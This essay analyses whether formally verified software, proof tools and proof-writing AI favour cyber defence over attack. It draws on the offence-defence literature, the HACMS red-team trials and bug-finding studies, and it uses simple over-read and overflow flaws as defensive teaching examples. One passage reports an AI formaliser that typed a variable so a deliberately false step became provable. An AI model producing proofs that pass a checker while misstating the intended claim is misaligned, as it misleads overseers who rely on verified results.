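# Is formally verified software dual-use or defence-dominant? Judging differential progress in protective technologies

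## What is formally verified software, and in what senses could it be dual-use?

Formally verified software comes with a machine-checked mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. The approach dates from the late 1960s, when the computer scientists Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare showed how to prove facts about a program without running it. Industry took little interest before the end of the 1980s. Today verified code handles more than a billion access decisions a second on Amazon's cloud, does cryptography for Firefox and the Linux kernel, and helps British air traffic controllers spot conflicts between aircraft. The US National Academies' report *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes all of these systems and calls formal methods the "gold standard" for assurance.

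They are still exceptions, because verification has been slow and few people have the expertise to do it. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took 20 person-years, according to the essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* AI models that write proofs are now reducing that work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, and had found bugs in the process that people had missed for years.

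If proofs become easy to produce, much of the world's software could become harder to attack, but attackers might benefit too. People usually call a technology "dual-use" if it serves both protective or peaceful ends and harmful or military ones, but they mean several different things by the term. "Formal verification" is also a loose label, covering programs, tools and lately AI models. A small example helps to distinguish these meanings.

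### A function with a missing check

Suppose a server stores each message it receives and has a function that returns part of a message, using a starting position and number of characters given in the request.

```
excerpt(message, length, start, count):
    for i = 0, 1, ..., count - 1:
        output message[start + i]
```

The message HELLO has length 5, with positions numbered 0 to 4. A request with start 1 and count 3 returns ELL. A request with start 0 and count 500 returns HELLO followed by the next 495 characters in the machine's memory, which might include another user's password. This happens because the programmer forgot to check that the request fits within the message.

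*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to mistakes of this kind, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something its owner does not want. The Internet Worm of 1988 exploited a bug similar to the one above. A program called fingerd copied input of any length into a space of limited size. According to the National Academies, that flaw had rarely caused anything worse than a mysterious crash until someone skilled went looking for it.

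A specification is a statement in formal logic of what a program must or must not do. For example, the English rule "never read outside the message" becomes the statement that, for every message and every request, each position p that the function reads satisfies 0 ≤ p < length. The request with start 0 and count 500 is a counterexample, a concrete input on which the program violates its specification.

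The repair is one line before the loop:

```
    if start + count > length: return an error
```

We can now prove the specification, assuming start and count are whole numbers, zero or greater. The loop reads positions start + i, where i is at most count − 1, so the highest position it can reach is start + count − 1. The loop only runs when start + count ≤ length, so that position is at most length − 1, the last one in the message. The lowest position is start, which is at least 0, so every read falls inside the message.

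That argument holds for messages of any length and for any request, because the letters can stand for any values. But it proves only what the specification states. A version of the function that always returned an error would also "never read outside the message", and so would one that showed the message to someone with no right to see it.

Proofs about real programs are too long and tedious for people to check by eye, so a program called a proof checker does it. It goes through a proof step by step and accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that this suits AI well, because it doesn't matter how much nonsense a model produces on the way to a proof. The checker rejects whatever is invalid and the model has to try again. Because the checker is small, it is a good place to concentrate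 trust.

### What the proof takes for granted

The repaired function can still fail, because its proof assumed that start + count is the ordinary sum of two numbers. Many programs store numbers in 32 bits, where they go up to 4,294,967,295 and then start again at 0. If start is 4,294,967,295 and count is 2, such a program computes their sum as 1. Since 1 is less than 5, the request passes the check, and the function reads a position about four billion places past the end of HELLO.

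The algebra is right about whole numbers and wrong about that machine. With a model of the machine that includes the wrap-around, nobody could complete the proof, and the step that fails points straight at the problem. (The cure is to reject the request if count > length, and then if start > length − count, so that no sum can overflow.)

The trusted base is everything a proof takes for granted, including the proof checker, the model of the machine and the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for the verification company Runtime Verification, point out in *The proof is in the spec* that no checker can settle whether the model matches the real program or whether the specification captures what people wanted.

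Trusted bases differ a lot in size. The seL4 team wrote an abstract description of the kernel and proved security properties of it. They then proved that the C code behaves as the description requires and that the binary (the compiled program the processor executes) behaves as the C code does. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes proofs directly about the binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules, has a larger trusted base. Its developers have a specification in the proof language Lean and link it to the production code, which is in another language, by heavy testing rather than proof (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026).

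All of these go by the name "formally verified". The programmer Alperen Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people mean different things by the phrase, and he has a point. The Claude proofs show why the exact scope of a proof matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that 239 entry points in the 123 libraries are proved to exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes, in a model of a single-threaded program running under Linux on a RISC-V processor. This is a strong result about a very large set of inputs, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of bug, and most computers in use have x86 or other chips, for which the compiled code would be different.

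### Other ways to look for the flaw

Proof competes with several cheaper methods, and some of them matter later because attackers can use them too.

In ordinary testing, a developer picks some inputs and compares the results with the right answers. With start 1 and count 3, HELLO gives ELL whether or not the program checks the length, so a developer who tried only sensible requests would not notice that the check was missing. Tests commonly miss defects in this way. The National Academies cite studies in which deployed software had defects in code that tests had already exercised, but not in the precise way needed to expose them.

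Fuzzing tests a program by automatically generating huge numbers of random inputs and checking for crashes or stray reads. A fuzzer would expose the missing check almost at once, but the wrap-around flaw is harder to find. A fuzzer that drew start and count at random from the full 32-bit range would hit it, for a five-character message, about once in 700 million tries. Practical fuzzers do better by favouring extreme values, but failing to find the flaw never proves that it is absent.

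Model checking examines every state that a finite model of the system can reach. If we shrink the example to messages of at most 8 characters and numbers from 0 to 15, which wrap round to 0 after 15, there are 2,304 combinations of length, start and count. A model checker would try them all and find the wrap-around flaw (start 15 and count 2 add up to 1). Engineers mostly use the method on protocols and on programs that do several things at once, where the counterexample is a sequence of events. But a clean result for small sizes need not hold for large ones.

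Automated solvers, mainly SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, work on a logical formula. Here the formula would describe a request that passes the check and still leads to a read outside the message. The solver either finds values that satisfy the formula, which are a counterexample, proves that none exist, or runs out of time. Much of this needs no human help. On the British air traffic system, an earlier type of automatic prover completed more than 150,000 small proofs in about three hours. Loops are harder for solvers, though. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the developers of Dafny, a verification language that Amazon uses, acknowledges that programmers often have to add hints, such as a fact that stays true each time round a loop, and that most programmers have never learned how. Accepting a solver's result also usually means trusting the solver, which is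 a much bigger program than a proof checker.

With an interactive theorem prover such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person (or now an AI) writes a proof and the tool checks it. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* calls these tools the most powerful and trustworthy in the field, but says that even experts find the proofs slow and error-prone to write. seL4 had 10,000 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof at launch, and the proofs have since grown to more than a million lines.

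The best evidence that the extra labour reduces bugs comes from a 2011 experiment by Xuejun Yang and colleagues, recounted by the National Academies. Yang's team built a fuzzer that generates random C programs, fed the programs to several compilers and looked for disagreements. They found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream compilers. In about six years of processor time, they found only a handful in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, and all of those were in parts the proof did not cover. CompCert is only one program, though, and an unusually well-specified one.

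### Three meanings of dual-use

Export lawyers usually call something dual-use if it has both civil and military uses. By that standard, verified software is dual-use. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme in which engineers built a quadcopter drone on seL4, and the drone withstood a test team's attempts to hack it. Developers had earlier used SPARK, the programming language behind the air traffic system, to write software that helps naval crews operate helicopters at sea.

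The United States controls the export of some verification tools. Entry 4D993 of *The Commerce Control List* covers "program" proof and validation software that uses mathematical techniques and is meant for programs of more than 500,000 source-code instructions. That is roughly double the 250,000 lines of the air traffic system, which the National Academies think may be the largest formally proven system yet. The only stated reason for control is anti-terrorism, while software for delivering "intrusion software" has its own entry, 4D004, with reasons that include national security. Regulators therefore see both a civil and a military side to proof tools, but much ordinary engineering also has military customers, and the entry is not evidence that anyone has used a proof tool to do harm.

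Security researchers more often use "dual-use" to mean that a technology can both protect and harm. They worry that a method for making software safe also helps people break into it. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026), a paper on using language models to look for memory errors, acknowledges that attackers could use the same capability to find and exploit bugs. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to prevent it. A technology is defence-dominant if its spread makes successful attacks harder overall, even when attackers have it too. Fuzzers show that a tool can be both dual-use and good for defenders. When they were first used at scale, people feared that they would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster. Anthropic grants that they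 did, but fuzzers also became a standard part of how open-source projects protect themselves.

The remaining sense of "dual-use" is specific to AI. Work done for safety may also advance AI in general, an effect known as capability spillover. Proof-writing is an obvious candidate because a model that can prove things about software can also prove other things. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented a complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude had written in 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean. The proof made no software safer, but it shows how general the ability is. It does not show whether work on software proofs makes models better at anything else, which is what spillover would require. Spillover matters because the case for funding verification often rests on differential technology development, the strategy of speeding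 up risk-reducing technologies or slowing down risk-increasing ones so that protection arrives first. Protective work would serve that strategy poorly if it also sped up the risk-increasing technologies.

### Program, tool and proof-writing AI

The Anthropic project included all three kinds of object: the compiled programs with their no-crash proofs; Claude, which wrote the proofs; and Rocq, which checked them. Judging all three together as dual-use or defence-dominant quickly leads to mistakes.

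The harmlessness of a verified program is little evidence that the verification tool is harmless. An attacker who obtains the repaired excerpt function and its proof learns mainly that requests outside the message will fail, which is almost no help in a break-in (though in the civil and military sense the program works for whoever owns it, as the drone did). But running a verification tool on the *unrepaired* function produces start 0, count 500, which is a working attack on every server that still has the old code. Similarly, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that formal verification of a draft of TLS 1.3, which secures connections on the web, helped to find an attack that let an adversary impersonate a client. The discovery was useful to the protocol's designers because it was still a draft, but the same discovery about a protocol already in service would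 be very useful to a spy.

A verdict on the tool does not carry over to the AI either, so someone could be comfortable publishing Rocq but hesitate to release a model that writes proofs for it. Rocq's proof checker accepts or rejects proofs, and it is hard to see how anyone could use that to break into a computer. The models that write the proofs can do much more. Anthropic reports that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, became good at exploiting vulnerabilities without explicit training for it. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching vulnerabilities.

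The inference also fails in the other direction, because a dangerous model can write a valid proof. The British research agency ARIA wrote in a 2026 call for projects, quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". If the checker accepts a proof about the excerpt function, it doesn't matter whether the model that wrote it could also do harm.

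This only works if someone other than the model is responsible for the specification. Tolmach and Klaus give an example of what can happen otherwise. Researchers gave an AI system that translates mathematics into Lean a deliberately false step, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system wrote the statement with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise can never hold, and anything follows from it. The false step had become a provable theorem, and a proof checker would have accepted a proof of it.

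## What makes a technology favour defence over attack?

Fuzzers help both attackers and defenders, so calling them dual-use doesn't settle which side gains more. Scholars of war had argued for decades over whether particular technologies favour attack or defence before writers on cyber security borrowed their ideas.

### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked why states that only want to be left alone still arm against each other. In a security dilemma, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they arm in response, and everyone may end up worse off. Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Bars on the windows of a house, by contrast, protect the people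 inside without threatening anyone except burglars.

In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables, one of which is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis asks how much a state must spend to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack it. If fifty cents is enough, the state can answer an extra $100 million with $50 million. That threatens the rival less than the original build-up threatened the state, so the rival's next increase is smaller still and the arms race dies down. If it takes two dollars, both sides may do better to spend on attack, and in a crisis both have a reason to strike first.

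The other variable is whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in disarmament talks between the world wars, thought a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thinks some distinctions are possible. A purely defensive weapon, such as a fort with fixed guns, can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. Many weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they have to wait for enemy planes to come to them, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences over the battlefield.

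Together, the two variables give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can often be secure at the same time |
| Offensive and defensive arms look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get some warning of it | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms |

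Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world. Its leaders believed that a quick attack would win, saw little difference between preparing to attack and preparing to defend, and rushed to mobilise before their enemies did. They were wrong about attack, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks Europe would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood their weapons. So a technology that favours defence may do little for peace while people believe it favours attack.

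A verified program is fairly easy to classify as defensive under Jervis's distinction. Like a fort, it stays where its owner put it and keeps intruders out, although a safe base can also make it easier to attack someone else. A tool that searches for flaws is harder to classify, because it does the same thing whether its user means to fix them or exploit them.

### A ratio of costs

Jervis's question about dollars suggests measuring the offence-defence balance as a ratio of costs. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces.

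Suppose a defender has spent $1 million and an attacker would need $3 million to win, a ratio of 3:1. At that ratio, if the attacker adds $600,000, the defender can offset it with $200,000. A new technology that raised the ratio to 5:1 would favour defence, because the attacker would then need $5 million to beat the same $1 million. A rich attacker could still beat a poor defender.

Such ratios often change with the amount spent, but some uses of them tacitly assume that they are fixed, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* If 3:1 were fixed for a type of conflict, $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million, and $300 million just enough to beat $100 million. But suppose a defender is building a wall along a 100-mile border at $1 million a mile. The first $50 million buys half a wall, which attackers can walk round. The next $50 million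 closes the gap and adds far more protection. Similarly, France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but never extended it along the Belgian one, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in the Second World War.

The balance can therefore change as both sides spend more, even if nobody invents anything.

### Why more effort can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this idea to zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that a program's developers and users don't know about. Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz, exploited four of them in Windows.

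In their model, a system has N flaws, and an attacker and a defender both search for them. The defender patches every flaw it finds, so the attacker gets a zero-day only by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. Let A be the attacker's effort and D the defender's, in units chosen so that one unit finds one flaw on average. Then

expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

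| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides make little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. At this stage, more effort by both sides leads to more zero-days. But the number of flaws is finite. Past five units of effort, the defender's progress in closing them off outweighs the attacker's progress in finding them, and at ten there is nothing left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

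The ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's moves in the same way. If the defender puts in D units of effort, the attacker needs 10/(10 − D) units to expect to find one zero-day. The ratio is about 1.1:1 when the defender puts in 1 unit, falls to 0.4:1 at 5 units, and returns to about 1.1:1 at 9. At 10 units, no amount of attacker effort is enough. Measuring the balance at just one of these points could therefore give a misleading idea of which side the technology helps.

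A better search tool works like extra effort for both sides. Doubling each side's effort from 2 units to 4 raises expected zero-days from 1.6 to 2.4, but doubling it from 5 to 10 lowers them from 2.5 to zero. A proof is another way to try to reach zero, the bottom row of the table, by ruling out a whole class of flaws without finding them one by one.

The model assumes that the two sides discover flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that discoveries keep pace with effort until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that diminishing returns don't change the basic pattern. Dropping the independence assumption helps the defender, because two sides with similar automated tools will tend to find the same flaws. New flaws are more of a problem because developers change software all the time, so defenders have to find most of the flaws in their systems and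 do it faster than new ones arrive.

Where we are on the curve also matters. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find, in which case defensive searching would barely reduce the attackers' supply of flaws. The model gives the same result near the top of the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-run effect of automated bug-finding ambiguous, and later writers on AI have not settled the question. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments for offensive advantage and nine for defensive advantage. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that AI will give attackers opportunities in the short term and defenders an advantage in the long term, which matches the pattern in the table.

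Many defenders may never reach the lower rows. The model treats everyone who wants flaws fixed as a single defender, but Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that most companies invest little in security. They cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. If a company does nothing while attackers increase their effort from one unit to five, its exploitable flaws also rise from one to five. Murphy and Stone accept that AI may bring formal verification to some well-equipped companies, but say this doesn't describe most companies.

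Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same rise and fall in other conflicts if the defender can eventually cover every point an attacker might use, and if full cover at a point stops the attack there. Missile defence of a warship probably doesn't meet these conditions. If each interceptor succeeds 80% of the time, ten interceptors against ten missiles let two through on average, and a hundred against a hundred let through twenty. The defender can't get full cover from interceptors, so scaling up both sides keeps helping the attacker.

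### Does the balance belong to a technology at all?

Slayton (2017) argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that sweeping claims about cyberspace favouring attack or defence are misguided, because a balance exists only between particular adversaries with particular skills and technologies. She defines the balance by comparing the value of an operation minus its costs for each side. The costs depend mainly on how well an organisation manages complex technology, so the same software could be easy to attack in one company and hard to attack in another. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on the article, adds that attackers and defenders need similar skills, so armed forces can stay ready to attack by practising defence. It attributes any apparent advantage for attackers mainly to their simpler goals and to defenders' poor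 management of their systems.

Slayton's main evidence is Stuxnet, an attack that people often cite to show how easy offence is. In her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions, a ratio of very roughly 10:1 in the defender's favour. But both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so neither was likely to care much about the cost. This is a good reason to include value in the calculation, because a high cost won't deter an attacker who expects a much larger gain.

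Stuxnet is only one case, and Slayton describes her figures as order-of-magnitude estimates made after the event. Better data are hard to find. When she asked an organiser of a US National Security Agency defence exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took, he said they didn't record the number.

Her objection defeats a claim such as "cyberspace favours defence", which ignores who is fighting whom, but a claim about how a technology changes the balance can survive it. Suppose a particular attacker and defender both receive the technology while their skills and goals stay the same. If a successful attack would then require more resources than before for nearly every such pair, it is reasonable to call the technology defence-dominant, even if some of the defenders are still losing. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow for this usage, since they let a balance describe a typical pair of actors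 as well as a specific one.

The answer will sometimes differ between pairs of attacker and defender. If the repaired and proved version of the excerpt function arrives in a routine update, it protects both a bank with a large security team and a small clinic with no security staff, as long as the clinic installs updates. But somebody has to run a tool that finds flaws and act on the results. The bank will do that and may gain on its attackers. The clinic won't, but a criminal gang might run the tool on the clinic's software. A verified program can therefore count as defence-dominant more easily than a verification tool can. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) reaches a similar view of AI-powered cyber tools in general, finding that the advantage varies from tool to tool and that decisions about research and deployment can shape it.

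### Accelerating defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, wants people to use the offence-defence balance to choose which technologies to build. He calls this approach d/acc and set it out in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he says the technologies should shift the balance towards defence without handing more power to central authorities.

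His reason is that he thinks decentralised, democratic and liberal societies do best when defence is easy. When it is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered, while mountains and rivers protected people elsewhere. He would like technology to make the world more like the places with mountains and rivers.

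Buterin counts something as cyber defence when reasonable people would easily agree on who the attacker is, as when someone breaks into a digital wallet. Bitcoinist quotes his list of technologies that could stop a hostile AI from hijacking computers, which includes formal verification, secure hardware and sandboxing (isolating a program from the rest of the machine). These all limit what an intruder can do, and none gives its owner a new way into anyone else's computer.

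Vitalik Buterin returned to verification in May 2026, replying to people who had concluded that AI bug-finding would make secure code impossible. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* quotes his reply that he has "a much more optimistic take", in large part because of AI-assisted formal verification. According to Bankless, he also stressed that verification does not guarantee security, because a proof can miss critical assumptions or fail to cover the ways real attackers get in.

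Proofs fit the condition about central authorities quite well, because anyone with a proof checker can verify them without trusting the company that wrote the program. The AI models that write proofs fit it less well, because a handful of companies own the best models.

Critics have questioned whether technology shifts the balance as much as Buterin's approach requires. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is sceptical of such predictions, noting that death rates in conflict show no apparent long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, grants that this hints at some kind of stability but objects that deaths don't measure the balance.

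A shift towards defence could lead to more deaths. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model of two states that helps to explain why. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and do relatively little damage. When attack has a moderate advantage, states need a lot of arms to deter each other, and the wars that do break out are large.

That result is also awkward for d/acc. In the model, as in Buterin's argument, a strong defensive advantage is best, but a small step towards it can make things worse if attack starts out far ahead. It is unclear how much this matters for software. The model is about states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack, so it is more relevant to cyber conflict between governments than to a clinic trying to keep criminals out.

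### Supposing that both sides have it

These arguments suggest a fairly simple test. Under this test, a technology favours defence against a particular kind of attack if that attack is harder to carry out when both sides have the full technology, and the skill and money to use it well, than when neither side has it.

The test assumes that both sides have the technology because most technologies spread. A defence that works only while attackers lack it gives the defender a temporary advantage. But because the test assumes that both sides have the technology in full, it ignores the transition. In the zero-day model, a search tool that eventually takes both sides to ten units of effort passes the test, but attackers do better during the transition. A technology that passes may therefore still need careful handling while it spreads.

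Encryption clearly favours defence when the attack is reading other people's messages as they cross a network. An eavesdropper can use the best cipher to protect their own messages, but it doesn't help them read anyone else's. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. If the cipher has no weakness that allows a shortcut, a machine that tried a trillion keys a second would take about ten billion billion years to try them all. Adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the people sending messages.

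Strong encryption can help the attacker when the attack is extortion. Ransomware gangs break into a company's network, encrypt its files and demand money for the key. The encryption has to be strong, because a victim could undo weak encryption without paying. Encrypting the files beforehand does not help the victim, since the gang can encrypt them again. Encryption still seems to do more good than harm overall, because backups can make the extortion much less effective, while people who send messages over a network that strangers control have no good substitute for encryption.

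Nuclear missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a different target, clearly favour attack. Suppose two countries have 100 land-based missiles each, and one launches a surprise strike to destroy the other's missiles on the ground so that it can't retaliate. Suppose also that it takes two warheads to be confident of destroying one missile. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 50 missiles and has none left to face the other 50. If both countries have ten warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 100 by firing 20 of its own, and it still has 80. Jervis warned that if both superpowers relied on missiles like these, they could end up in the doubly dangerous world, where even a country that only wanted to keep what it had would be tempted to fire first.

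## What does a proof deny an attacker, and what does it leave open?

A proof is meant to reach the point in the zero-day model where the attacker has no flaws left to find, whereas testing and patching usually stop short of it. Stopping short matters because an attacker often needs only one flaw, while the defender has to deal with all of them. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* gives this asymmetry as the reason people describe cyber security as favouring attackers.

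### Most of the flaws, or all of them

Suppose a program has N flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker finds each of them with probability p. If the discoveries are independent, the attacker misses all N with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p set at 5%, the formula gives:

| Flaws left | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
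|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% |
| 30 | 78.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 0 | 0% |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows p for a real program. Removing 70 of the 100 flaws takes a lot of work and still leaves the attacker with better than a three-in-four chance. Removing the last five lowers that chance by more (22.6 percentage points) than removing the first 70 did (20.9).

The independence assumption is doubtful, though, because attackers differ in skill. If half of them find each flaw with probability 10% and the other half never find any, p still averages 5%, but removing 70 of 100 flaws lowers the chance of a break-in only from 50.0% to 47.9%.

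Flaws also differ in how easy they are to find, and this can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 70 of the 100 flaws are easy to find (p is 7%) and 30 are hard (p is 1 in 300). The average is again 5% and the chance of a break-in with all 100 is again 99.4%, but removing the 70 easy ones cuts that chance to 9.5%.

There is a little evidence that different groups tend to find the same flaws. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay on how philanthropists could support verification, repeats a vulnerability seller's claim that when one group finds a zero-day, a dozen others find it within a day or two because they all run similar AI models. This account is third-hand, but if it is right, defenders who run those models first will remove the flaws that attackers were about to find.

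That protection lasts until a better model comes out. If p then rises to 5% for each of the 30 hard flaws, the chance of a break-in goes back up to 78.5%. With no flaws left, the chance stays at zero whatever p is.

The attacker's chance falls to zero only for flaws that the proof rules out. If a proof of memory safety for one component rules out 95 of the 100 flaws, but the attacker can also reach the code containing the other five, the attacker still has a 22.6% chance. Eliminating a class of flaws from a whole component therefore helps most when attackers can't easily bypass that component.

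### A helicopter, a quadcopter and a kernel

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) had penetration testers attack vehicles running verified software. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that this "Red Team" received all the source code and documentation, and had six weeks to attack the vehicles in each round. The testers could not touch the hardware, which the programme assumed to be correct.

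The Red Team easily compromised the original vehicles. It took over a quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator, crashing the operator's computer and then posing as the operator. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team took less than an hour to compromise Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

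Engineers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software, writing much of it in a language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the new software was memory-safe and that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The Red Team spent six weeks trying to break into this version and failed.

In the next, harder test, the engineers installed seL4 on the computer that talked to the ground station and split it into two partitions, one for the critical software and one for ordinary Linux with a camera program. They expected the Linux partition to have vulnerabilities, so they gave the Red Team full administrator rights there, as if a first attack had already succeeded. The Red Team wrecked the camera program, once while the quadcopter was flying, but could not escape the partition or disturb the flight.

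The seL4 proofs predict this result. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by members of the seL4 team, explains that one of the proofs establishes integrity, which means that a component cannot change data unless the system's access policy allows it to. The proof covers every sequence of requests that a component could make to the kernel, including any that a hostile administrator might invent.

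This kind of isolation changes which flaws count towards N. Linux still had all its flaws, but an attacker could no longer use them to reach the flight controls. Proofs about one small kernel had protected the controls from flaws in a much larger body of unverified code.

In February 2017, the helicopter flew around hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it. The attack disabled some subsystems but didn't affect flight safety. DARPA's *HACMS* adds that hackers at DEF CON, a large security conference, also failed to hack the drone in a later challenge.

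This is strong evidence that the rebuilt vehicles were hard to attack, but it doesn't show how much the proofs contributed. The engineers also added authentication to a drone that had accepted unencrypted commands, split its software into parts and rewrote it in a safer language. Each of these changes would have stopped some of the original attacks. Nobody gave the Red Team a vehicle with the same design and an unverified kernel. A few failed attacks also can't show that no flaws remain, because in the table above an attacker facing five flaws still fails 77% of the time.

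The engineers did not verify all of the helicopter's software. Its flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the computer running seL4 stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

### Verified code under random testing

The random tests of CompCert and its rivals allow a fairer comparison, because all the compilers faced the same test. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reports bugs in the middle stages of every compiler tested except CompCert, whose proof covers those stages. The few bugs found in CompCert were in its front end, which its developers had not yet verified (they later did), and in its model of the hardware. CompCert also does less optimisation than its rivals, which leaves less room for bugs. That may explain part of the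 difference, but it is unlikely to explain why the tests found no bugs at all in CompCert's middle stages.

A more recent trial used an AI attacker. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a tester removed the proofs so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then had Claude attack it over a weekend. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code in 105 million fuzzing runs.

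It did find two bugs elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which had no proofs, crashes on a 156-byte file whose headers give the size of its contents as several exabytes. The other bug is in the runtime of Lean, a leading proof tool. The runtime is part of Lean's trusted base, and every compiled Lean program relies on it. To give a program n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, but if n is 2^64 − 1, that sum wraps round to 23. The excerpt function had the same mistake before it was repaired.

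### Proofs of the wrong specification

The bugs in these trials were all outside what the proofs covered. A program can also be wrong despite a complete and valid proof if its specification is wrong.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a bug in security software that AI agents wrote and verified. One routine in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, packs bits of the message into coefficients. The agents' code always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The prover accepted the code, but ordinary tests exposed the mistake by comparing the program's results with published answers for the larger versions.

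People make such mistakes too. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that the IronSpec tool found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, each of which would have let an incorrect program pass. *MutDafny* (2025) describes another study that found 16 faults in three verified distributed systems, some of which came from wrong or incomplete specifications. One of these systems was supposed to recognise repeated requests, but the program still verified after the researchers disabled that feature with a small patch.

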